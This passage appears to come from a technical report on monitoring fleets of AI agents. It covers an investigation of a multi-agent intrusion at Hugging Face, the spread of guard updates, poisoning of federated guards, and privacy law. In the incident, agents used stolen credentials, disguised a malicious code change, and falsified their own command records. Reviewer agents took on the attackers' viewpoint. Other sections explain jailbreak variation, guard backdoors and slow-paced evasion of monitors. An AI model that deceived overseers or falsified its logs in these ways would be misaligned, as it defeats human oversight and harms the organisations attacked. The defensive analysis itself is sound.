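The investigation gives some idea of what searching for a link between agents, in this case a message board, can add. OpenAI first supplied a selection of about 285 records, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched the relevant week for records that mentioned the message board and supplied 1,196. Because the first set was a selection, the difference does not measure how many agents a search for signs of intrusion would miss. Still, the larger set led the investigators to revise and expand their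 account.

To test its coverage, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their records produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

This was a reconstruction by people who already knew there had been an attack, so it doesn't show how many harmless groups of cooperating agents a live detector would flag. An organisation could find out by running the detector on several weeks of normal work before letting it stop anything.

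### The work of reading everything

After a service links the records, a person or a model still has to read them. Many of the roughly 1,300 records in the Hugging Face investigation were millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per record.

These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the agent reviewing its record did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first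 might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out. An organisation can reduce this risk by having a different model do the review and having people check some of the original records. It can also save money by using links between agents to choose which records to review. For example, a cheap search for agents that used the same unexpected channel would leave far fewer records for the expensive reviewer.

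### Agents and channels that remain outside

A central service can link only the activity that reaches it. During the attack, some agents exchanged files through an outside service or Hugging Face datasets, and these exchanges are missing from the copy of the message board that the investigators studied. Parts of many agents' records were also missing, often because their working environments had reset. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

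Some of the records that did arrive were false. Agents developed a way to make their record show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of the records, about 7 percent, contain clear signs of this. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the method, so they could have missed more skilful uses. A central service that adds up scores from falsified records would get a total that is too low.

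Boundaries between organisations are harder to overcome than missing records. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face had the evidence of the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI later found some credentials and asked about them, which allowed the two companies to compare credentials and connect the reasoning to the break-in.

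An attacker can create such boundaries on purpose by splitting the work among several model providers. The activist with the stolen keys already used more than one model and had sub-agents check the models' findings.

A model provider cannot see the activity of agents that run on local models. A company can require the local agents on its own laptops to send their records to a central service, and can then link those records like any others. An attacker who runs a local model on private hardware sends no records to anyone, so a defender can start collecting records of the operation only when the attacker's agents reach someone else's network.

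## How does a whole fleet learn from an attack on one device, and what can go wrong?

A fleet is all the devices that one organisation or vendor looks after. Once a central service has the records of an attack on one device, it can use them to protect devices that the attack has not reached yet. Suppose a monitor on one laptop stops a coding agent from installing the unapproved package in the poisoned-file example. Agents on thousands of other laptops may read the same file tomorrow. The vendor can send those laptops a rule against the package, or retrain a guard model on records from many devices. It can also let each device train its own copy of the guard model and send back only the changes to the model.

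### Sending out a rule

The laptop sends the record of the blocked installation to the central service. There, an analyst or a language model picks out a detail that identifies the attack, such as the package's name, and writes a rule that blocks anything matching it. The team tests the rule on records of ordinary work to see what it would have blocked by mistake, then publishes it. Each laptop downloads the rule and applies it to later commands.

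CrowdStrike's endpoint sensor receives some of its detections from a central system. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company's engineers write patterns of suspicious behaviour in that system, a validator checks them, and the company sends them to the sensors in a file. The sensor's code doesn't change, so the company can respond to a new attack technique without releasing new software.

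People can read such a rule and withdraw it if it causes trouble, but an attacker can get around it by renaming the package. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well rules and retrained guards cope with similar changes to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Each defence received one successful example of each jailbreak method, and a language model wrote a thousand variations on it. One defence turned the variations into text-matching rules, while another used them to retrain an eight-billion-parameter guard.

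The rules cut the success rate of further attacks by the same methods more than 15-fold, but they were much less effective when the attacker altered the method, for example by switching to a different cipher. The retrained guard cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the same methods and more than 15-fold for altered ones, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests. These were simulated attacks on 2024 chat models, so the exact factors may not apply to today's agents.

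### Retraining a guard on pooled records

To retrain a guard centrally, the vendor collects records from many devices and labels each record as harmless or an attack. It trains a new version on both old and new examples, because a model trained only on new attacks may no longer recognise old ones. It then tests the new version and replaces the old one. If the guard runs on the devices, each device has to download the new file, which is about 0.6 gigabytes for a classifier the size of AgentRedGuard.

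Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how well a jailbreak detector works without retraining. They arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 in the order they would have appeared. A detector trained only on the first month's data initially missed 0.2 percent of the jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 percent. In a comparison with the false-positive rate held at 0.1 percent, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent.

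The retraining needed no new labels from people. Each week the detector labelled the new requests, and Piet and colleagues trained the next version on those labels. This worked as well as having people label everything, because most new jailbreaks resembled slightly older ones. It fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector may label the attack harmless and then learn from that mistake.

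For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second check that separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it accompanies. It then attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful and tests whether a model answers them. This check missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector but caught some new ones that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues did not test either method against attackers who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

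A guard can also select its own new training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with 137 million parameters, small enough for a laptop, that updates itself when a prompt lies far from anything in its training data. In simulated waves of new jailbreaks, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard. About 97 percent of the prompts it flagged as unfamiliar were jailbreaks, but that share depends on how many jailbreaks the test contained. In ordinary work, where attacks are rare, many unfamiliar prompts would be harmless, and a guard that treated them all as attacks would learn to block legitimate requests.

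These studies replay or simulate attacks, so they don't show that an attack on one customer improves another's protection in live use. The evidence for that comes mainly from vendors. In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike claims that telemetry from its sensors strengthens its detection models, but it gives no detection rates with and without that telemetry. Piet and colleagues note that the most accurate test would use real traffic from model providers, but privacy restrictions prevent this. The same restrictions can also leave vendors with less material for retraining if they can't read their customers' content.

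### Training on the devices

Federated learning avoids pooling the records. A central server sends the current guard to the devices, and each device trains its copy for a while on its own records. The devices return their changed parameters but keep the records. The server averages the parameters into a new shared guard, sends it out, and starts the next round. In the usual version of the method, which Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, credits to McMahan and colleagues (2017), devices with more data count for more:

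*w*<sub>new</sub> = (*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*) *w*<sub>1</sub> + (*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*) *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + (*n*<sub>K</sub>/*n*) *w*<sub>K</sub>

Here *K* is the number of devices in the round, *w*<sub>1</sub> is the set of parameters that the first device returns, *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total number of examples on all *K* devices. The server applies the formula to each parameter separately.

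Jayathilaka trained a small detector of planted instructions on 407 prompts, divided among three participants with very different shares of malicious prompts. Under the formula, the participant with 203 of the prompts would have half the influence. The federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, but so did an identical detector trained centrally. Because both scored perfectly, the test can't show whether federated training reduces accuracy. Jayathilaka attributes the perfect scores partly to the small, controlled dataset.

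In a harder test, *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) trained a network intrusion detector for ten simulated oilfield sites. Attacks made up between 14 and 95 percent of a site's traffic, and the detector had to distinguish 15 kinds of traffic. Its score, macro-F1, combines misses and false alarms for each kind and averages the results, with 1 being perfect. Training on pooled data gave 0.716, federated training gave 0.706, and training at each site alone gave 0.536, so federated training achieved about 94 percent of the improvement from pooling. It helped most with attacks that a site had rarely seen. One site working alone recognised 38 percent of password attacks, while the shared detector recognised 61 percent.

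Federated learning is a slow way to spread what one device learns from an attack, though. If 10,000 devices have equal amounts of data and only one has met the attack, that device's parameters make up one ten-thousandth of the average. Large models also require large uploads. Aljumaily and colleagues' detector has only 2,319 parameters, but with a guard the size of AgentRedGuard, the same fleet would have to upload about 5.7 terabytes per round. Training only a small part of the guard, as Yang and colleagues do, would reduce this.

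### How many devices the attack reaches first

While the vendor prepares and distributes its response, the attack continues. If it spreads at a steady rate, the number of new victims is:

new victims = attack rate × (time to detect and analyse + time to distribute)

Suppose an attack hits 200 devices an hour and the vendor needs an hour to detect and analyse it. If the vendor can then push a rule to every device in 15 minutes, the attack hits 200 × 1.25, or 250 devices. If each device instead fetches new rules once a day, the average wait is 12 hours and the attack hits 200 × 13, or 2,600 devices, more than a quarter of a fleet of 10,000. Even instant analysis would only reduce that to 2,400.

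One update to a central judge protects everyone who uses it, so distribution takes almost no time and the attack has about 200 victims. But the update helps only with actions that reach the judge. It can't stop an attack that a local monitor fails to escalate, or an edit that Claude Code's auto mode allows without a classifier call. Rules for such actions still have to reach each device, and an unmanaged laptop running a local model may receive no update at all.

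### The CrowdStrike outage

The fastest way to update a whole fleet also spreads mistakes the fastest. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors new detection patterns that made the computers crash. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

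The cause was a mismatch between the pattern type, which CrowdStrike had defined with 21 input fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every pattern in the tests and in earlier releases accepted any value in the 21st field, but one of the new patterns required a particular value there. The program that checked new patterns was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list. Because the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, this error crashed the whole computer.

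CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Machines that came online later were safe, but withdrawing the file didn't repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. About 99 percent of the Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, first inside the company and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the detection patterns didn't go through these stages. A Windows machine was at risk if it was online during those 78 minutes, ran a sensor version from February 2024 or later, and received the file.

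A central service can fail in the same way, as Cloudflare (2025) found. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. One filter is a model that estimates whether a request comes from a bot. The company sends the model's settings to its entire network every few minutes to keep up with new attacks. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the settings file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a size limit, and the software that handled traffic failed.

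On Cloudflare's older software, the same file didn't cause a crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. For a while the system alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare took just over three hours to restore most traffic. Once engineers had stopped the bad files and tested an old one, they deployed it and most traffic recovered within minutes, without any repairs to customers' computers. A faulty central guard can affect everyone at once, but it is usually easier to repair than a faulty guard on thousands of laptops.

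### Trying an update on 1 percent of the fleet

A vendor can limit the damage by first sending an update to a few devices, known as canaries. In a fleet of 10,000, it might try the update on 1 percent, or 100 devices, for an hour. If the update crashes them, the vendor withdraws it before the other 9,900 devices receive it. However, the hour's delay leads to about 200 more victims of the attack.

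The table compares the options for the same attack. The last column assumes that the vendor notices a fault one hour after starting to distribute the update, and that devices with a daily refresh fetch the update at random times.

| Method of release | New victims of the attack | Reach of a faulty update after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a central judge | 200 | Everyone who uses the judge |
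| Push to all devices in 15 minutes | 250 | 10,000 devices |
| Trial on 1 percent for an hour, then push | about 450 | 100 devices |
| Daily refresh | 2,600 | about 420 devices |

The daily refresh is a poor compromise here because it leaves almost six times as many victims as the trial and exposes more devices to a faulty update. An operator can also run a trial with a central judge by sending 1 percent of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one.

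Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty. In this example, the trial always leads to about 200 extra compromised devices, and it prevents 9,900 devices from crashing when the update is bad. If a crash is as harmful as a compromise, the trial is worthwhile when more than about 2 percent of updates are faulty. If a compromise is five times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 10 percent. Waiting does more harm when an attack accelerates. If the attack starts at 200 devices an hour and its rate doubles every hour, the trial leads to almost 700 extra compromised devices.

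Most updates aren't needed to stop an attack in progress. CrowdStrike's faulty file was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm. A vendor could reserve its fastest route for updates that counter an attack in progress, and run even those through a trial of a few minutes, which would be long enough to reveal a crash at start-up.

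A short trial on 100 devices won't reveal every fault. If a fault affects one device in 100, a random group of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including an affected device. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 10 percent. The canaries should therefore cover the different operating systems and software in the fleet. A guard that blocks too much legitimate work will cause a jump in alerts, but one that has become worse at detecting attacks may cause no visible change, because few canaries will be attacked within the hour. To catch that fault, the vendor has to replay recorded attacks before releasing the guard.

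After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection patterns in stages. A new pattern goes to canaries, then to successively larger groups, and the company collects telemetry at each stage before continuing or withdrawing the release. The company also fixed the particular error by checking the number of fields and preventing the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Customers can now choose where and when to install new patterns, and can pause them, but a paused sensor becomes less effective over time, according to *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* from the non-profit Center for Internet Security.

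Staging works only if every kind of change goes through it. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious software flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a separate system that sent settings to the whole network at once. Switching it off caused an outage that affected about 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Cloudflare then planned to release settings in phases and withdraw them automatically if something went wrong, and it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had completed the programme.

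### Hostile participants

CrowdStrike's error was an accident, but in federated learning an attacker can deliberately corrupt the model that protects the whole fleet, because every device helps train it. An attacker who controls one laptop can send the server any parameters and exaggerate the number of training examples behind them. The server can't easily check that number because it never receives the records.

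In a test by Aljumaily and colleagues, two of ten sites reversed their changes and multiplied them by four, and the score fell from 0.706 to 0.091. The attack works because the hostile changes can cancel out the honest ones. If all ten sites had equal amounts of data and started with the same change, the eight honest contributions would add up to 8 and the two hostile ones to −8, so the average change would be zero and the detector would learn nothing.

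Limiting the size of each change stopped this attack and kept the score at 0.691. In a fleet of 10,000 equal devices, a single attacker would need a change about 10,000 times the normal size to cancel out the others, and such a limit would easily catch it. But when three of the ten sites kept their changes just below the limit and all pushed in the same harmful direction, they still ruined the detector, and the score fell to 0.039.

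Stronger defences also examine the direction of each change. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest proposals for each parameter before averaging. Multi-Krum keeps only the contributions closest to one another. Aljumaily and colleagues' PVBRF-ID compares each contribution with a change computed from a small set of trusted data. The table gives their scores, using the version of PVBRF-ID that also scales down large contributions.

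| Method | No attack | Two of ten sites reverse their changes | Three of ten stay within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 |

The last column favors the two older methods because Aljumaily and colleagues tailored that attack to the limits of PVBRF-ID. They also tried comparing contributions with the previous round's average instead of the trusted data, and the attackers gradually took over that average. With only two hostile sites, the system rejected 85 percent of honest contributions, and the score fell to 0.012.

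Wrong labels do much less damage than crafted parameters. When two of the ten sites mislabelled their traffic, plain averaging lost only 0.033. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) had one of three participants mislabel 60 percent of its data. That participant's own accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 percent, while the shared detector's accuracy remained stable. *BRFID* combines decision trees from the participants instead of averaging parameters, so its result doesn't show that averaging is safe.

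Backdoors are harder to notice. A hostile participant trains the detector to treat any attack that carries a secret mark as normal traffic. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, a backdoor planted by two sites succeeded every time against plain averaging and 99 percent of the time against PVBRF-ID, yet the detector's ordinary scores barely changed. Trimmed mean reduced the backdoor's success to about 5 percent. Multi-Krum stopped it almost completely in five of ten runs and failed completely in the other five. A trial on canaries wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because only the attacker would use the mark.

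An attacker can also make a guard too strict. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes hostile participants who train their copies of a language model to refuse requests about a chosen topic, until the shared model also refuses those requests. The same method could plausibly teach a guard to block a particular company's software. Honest participants can also do harm if their records contain bad examples. In *FedDetox* (2026), a model without earlier safety training had a toxicity of 58.7 percent after training on participants' data that contained harmful content. Filtering the data on each device before training largely prevented this.

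Checking contributions for poisoning conflicts with federated learning's purpose of keeping each site's data private. Aljumaily and colleagues used only the contributions to guess a site's most characteristic kind of traffic, and their top three guesses included it 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Hiding individual contributions from the server prevents it from being used this way, but also prevents the usual checks for poisoning.

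PVBRF-ID splits each contribution between two servers, which test it together, though neither can read it alone. This takes about 19 times as much communication as plain averaging, and privacy is lost if the servers' operators share their data. Some of the cryptography was only simulated. The proof that the design's arithmetic stays accurate covers only models with fewer than about 524,000 parameters, far smaller than AgentRedGuard.

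A defence that rejects unusual contributions may also reject the most useful ones. Multi-Krum accepted 93.5 percent of contributions from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 40.7 percent from the third with the least typical. The first laptop hit by a new attack may send a contribution that looks just as unusual, and a server that examines only parameters can't easily tell it from a hostile one. An analyst who receives the record of the attack can check what happened and write a rule.

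## What does central telemetry cost in privacy?

An analyst can write a better rule with the full record of an attack than with a summary. But that record may contain a customer's medical details, a password or a colleague's private message. The more of these records a central service collects, and the longer it keeps them, the more harm a thief or a careless employee can do with them.

### What the records contain

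A record of an agent's work includes the employee's prompt and whatever the agent reads. For a coding agent, that means source code, configuration files and any passwords in them. For an agent that answers e-mail, it includes messages from people outside the company, who probably don't know that an agent has read them. The record can also include the model's reasoning. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest safety monitoring uses records that do.

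tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026) tells of an unnamed company whose engineer connected an AI application to an outside logging service during a hackathon. The logs contained summaries of customers' medical information, secret keys for the payment company Stripe that support staff had pasted in by accident, and the full text of a confidential memo about an acquisition. All of this was in plain text, the service kept it for 400 days, and the company had no data-processing agreement with the service. The story is second-hand and names nobody, but it is plausible, because developers need such logs to find out why an agent went wrong.

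Agent logs also tend to hold the same secret many times, because the harness sends the conversation so far with every request to the model. If an agent opens a password file after the third of 100 model calls, the password can appear in the remaining 97 requests. Deleting the record of the file access would leave those copies in place.

Some products, including Claude Code, leave the text out of their event exports by default and send only metadata such as times, session identifiers and tool names. Metadata still reveals a lot. An employee whose agent makes 200 tool calls in an eight-hour day leaves a time stamp every 2.4 minutes on average, enough to show when she started work and took a break, and how long she thought before approving an action. If the log also includes file names and network addresses, a folder named after a competitor and a connection to a law firm's server might reveal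 a planned takeover.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some companies avoid part of this risk by negotiating zero data retention with their model provider. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began requiring that every prompt and answer be stored for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying with other models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a company that uses Anthropic's own platform can turn storage on for one workspace and leave it off in the rest,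 so it could use Fable 5 for routine work and an older model for confidential work. Nothing changed for customers without a zero-retention agreement.

Anthropic wants the stored data so it can examine related requests together. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Others are espionage and data extortion. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of customers' credentials.

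Anthropic predicted that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential" in an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Its willingness to take that risk suggests that it believes its argument, but doesn't show that the argument is right.

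Even if the argument is right, it supports storing data for some time, not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic specifies only "a meaningful period of time". Neither the company nor its critics seem to have published an analysis of how the length of storage affects detection. Anthropic's own examples require different periods. An attacker can send hundreds of variations of a prompt within an hour, so a day's data might be enough to catch that, but an espionage campaign can last for months.

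If the service adds up suspicion scores, again with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, its chance of detecting an attack depends heavily on the attacker's pace. Suppose each step of an attack raises the score by one standard deviation, and the service knows which steps belong together. If the attacker takes one step a day, the service has a 33 percent chance of detecting the attack with seven days of data and a 99 percent chance with 30 days. If the attacker takes one step every five days, the chance is only 26 percent with 30 days of data and 88 percent with 90 days. An attacker who has read the published rule also knows how slowly to work to make detection unlikely.

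### What the customers objected to

Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, out of concern for customer data and confidential information, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains part of the worry. Anthropic can keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and an investigation might expose that content to people at a rival company.

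*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models at all. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and found two main obstacles. First, a company that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Second, many companies must follow rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. Help Net Security concludes that the customers objected to who did the review, not to the review itself. It adds that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so smaller companies may have had other complaints.

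In September, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models until it could offer a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Retention for at least 30 days is still the default under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November, although Willing's headline says Anthropic dropped the requirement. The temporary exemption generally covers only a customer's internal business applications and leaves the checks on each request in place. Anthropic can withdraw it at any time. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the new system entered public beta in November and still requires 30 days of storage, but in the customer's account.

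The exemption weakens the claim that stored data is essential, since Anthropic was willing to do without it for months. The company may have judged that a known bank is less likely to misuse the model than an unknown customer. But knowing the customer doesn't help with stolen credentials, because a thief using the bank's key looks like the bank.

### Breaches of monitoring suppliers

Attackers can steal any store of telemetry, and it often belongs to a supplier that the people in the records have never heard of. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, the interface through which developers reach its models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. OpenAI received a copy of the dataset on 25 November and published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*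 (2025) the next day.

The data could include users' names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account and organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, answers, passwords or access keys. OpenAI still warned users to expect phishing, because someone who knows a developer's name, employer and account ID can convincingly impersonate OpenAI. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began checking its other suppliers.

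In a second breach, in May 2026, hackers got into a cloud account of Braintrust, whose software records and evaluates the work of AI applications. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that they probably gained access to the keys that customers' applications use to call AI models. Braintrust confirmed that the breach affected one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. An attacker with such a key can immediately run models at the customer's expense and hide among its requests, as the activist in Anthropic's case did.

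OpenAI ruled out stolen prompts, and SecurityWeek mentions only keys in the Braintrust case, so a thief could learn more from complete agent records than either case suggests. Storing records longer also gives a thief more to copy. If a company produces the same amount of data every day, a 400-day store holds about 13 times as much as a 30-day store.

### Access by staff, courts and other departments

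People with permission can also read the records. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations stored under the 30-day rule, but if an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it. Anthropic says a tamper-proof log records each time they do. A false alarm can therefore expose a harmless conversation to a reviewer, as well as take up an analyst's time. If a customer sends a million prompts in a month and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, reviewers may open 1,000 harmless prompts.

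Courts and government agencies can demand stored records, so a provider that has stored nothing has little to hand over. Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days if the law requires it. Forrester's suggestion that safety monitoring now lies close to "potential government visibility" is speculative. It rests on the 30-day window matching one in a White House order, but by Forrester's own description, that order concerns companies sharing models with the government before release and doesn't mention customers' prompts.

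Once records exist, other departments may find uses for them. According to Forrester, Anthropic promises to use the data stored under the rule only for safety, and not to train new Claude models on it. But "safety" could include retraining a guard model on customers' records, and a law firm might object to even that use of its clients' documents.

### Monitoring the agent also monitors the employee

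A coding agent acts at an employee's request and through the employee's account, so a record of what the agent did is also a record of what the employee did. A security team needs this record to tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction. A manager could use the same record to count prompts, compare approval times or see when employees were idle.

Anthropic notes that large companies already monitor employees for insider threats and want help extending this to agents. Monitoring agents may reveal more about employees than the older monitoring did. A conventional log might show that an employee opened a spreadsheet, while an agent's log may contain his questions about it, including ones that show he doesn't understand his job. Employees who expect managers to read such questions may stop asking them or move to a personal account that the company cannot monitor.

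Putting the monitor on the laptop doesn't change this, because the employer administers the laptop. Moving the records from the model provider to the company's own cloud may even make them easier for managers to use, unless the company lets only its security staff access them. Exame reports that Anthropic's new system has one such safeguard, storing the records in a protected format that the customer's employees cannot read directly.

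### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including the employee who runs the agent. *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's data protection regulator (the IDPC), lists the regulation's main principles. An organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. It may collect only the data it needs for that purpose (data minimisation) and keep it in identifiable form only as long as needed (storage limitation). It must also protect the data and be able to prove that it has followed the principles.

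The GDPR's principles set no fixed storage period. The regulation does not ban storage, and much proprietary data, such as most source code, is not personal data, so Willing overstates the law in writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. But an organisation that stores prompts for 30 days must justify keeping the personal data in them that long. The missing analysis of the storage period is therefore both a legal and a technical weakness.

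*Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, states the test more strictly. An organisation should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and should limit storage to "a strict minimum". Applied to employees' data, this test would probably allow a company to record the commands an agent used to send a password outside the company. The company would find it much harder to justify ranking employees by how quickly they approve their agents' actions, because the ranking does nothing to stop leaks.

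The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

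These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the new dates cover the part of the Act containing all three articles.

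An agent that fixes software bugs is probably not high-risk, while one that screens job applicants probably is. If an employer used an AI system to rate its staff from their agents' logs, that system might also be high-risk, in which case it would need its own logs.

The recruiting agent's records contain applicants' names, careers and perhaps illnesses, so the GDPR requires the company to delete them as soon as it no longer needs them. The AI Act, however, requires the company to keep the system's logs for at least six months. This requirement doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR sets no specific retention period, so the exception doesn't establish when the company must delete the records.

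The company can reduce the conflict by separating events from content, because Article 12 requires a record of events rather than a copy of every document. It could keep the time, the tool, an applicant number and the recommendation for six months, and delete the CVs and prompts after 30 days. Deleting them would remove some evidence. If the company discovered in the fourth month that applicants had been hiding instructions to the agent in their CVs, it could list the recommendations but could not check the deleted CVs for hidden instructions.

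The six-month minimum covers logs under an organisation's control. A company that moves its logs from a vendor's servers to its own cloud account therefore probably takes on the duty to keep them.

### Is monitoring on the device private?

If the records stay on the laptop, no outside company holds a copy, and one theft exposes only one person's work. But the sensor on the laptop still has to read at least as much data as a central service would. A kernel sensor can record file access by every program on the laptop, so unless someone limits it to the agent's processes, it will also record personal activity, such as the employee opening her tax return.

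Keeping records on devices doesn't necessarily make them harder to steal. If attackers break into 1 percent of 10,000 people's laptops each year, and a central store of the same records has a 1 percent yearly chance of a complete breach, both arrangements expose the records of 100 people a year on average. Laptop breaches expose a few people at a time, while a central store exposes no one in most years but all 10,000 when it is breached. With real breach rates, either arrangement could expose fewer people on average.

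An attacker with access to an employee's laptop can often already read the employee's files, but the agent's log may also contain documents that the employee has since deleted or that the agent fetched from elsewhere. Claude Code, for example, stores its transcript in plain text, which any program running with the user's permissions can normally read.

| Where the records are | What one complete theft exposes | Who can normally read them | Who would receive a legal demand |
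|---|---|---|---|
| Each laptop | One employee's records | The employee and the company's administrators | The company |
| The company's own central store | All employees' records | Staff to whom the company gives access | The company, perhaps also its cloud provider |
| A model provider or monitoring vendor | Many companies' records | The provider's approved reviewers | The provider |

Most on-device monitors, including CrowdStrike's sensors, also send some data over the network, because an alert that stays on the laptop is of little use to a security team. If the agent uses a local model, the monitor may be the only reason any part of a prompt leaves the laptop.

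Providers usually keep some records even when they promise zero retention. Anthropic keeps safety classifier results under its zero-retention agreements. Under the new system, in which customers hold the data, Anthropic still receives an alert when its software finds a possible problem, although Metz reports that it cannot open the related data. An alert that someone at a named bank may be developing a cyberweapon is sensitive even without the prompt. Willing therefore advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

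A company can limit what leaves the laptop by sending only the time, an account number and the name of the rule the agent broke, and fetching the full record when an analyst asks for it. The analyst then has less information for deciding which alerts to pursue, and may be unable to get the full record if the laptop is offline or an attacker has deleted the log.

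## Can a central service find patterns without holding the content?

A provider can search its customers' records without storing them. In Anthropic's newest design, the customer keeps the records in its own cloud account, and software searches them there. OpenAI has a similar system. Companies can also reduce what leaves the laptop, for example by removing names and passwords or by sending only a single number about each agent, but sending less makes attacks harder to recognise.

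### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

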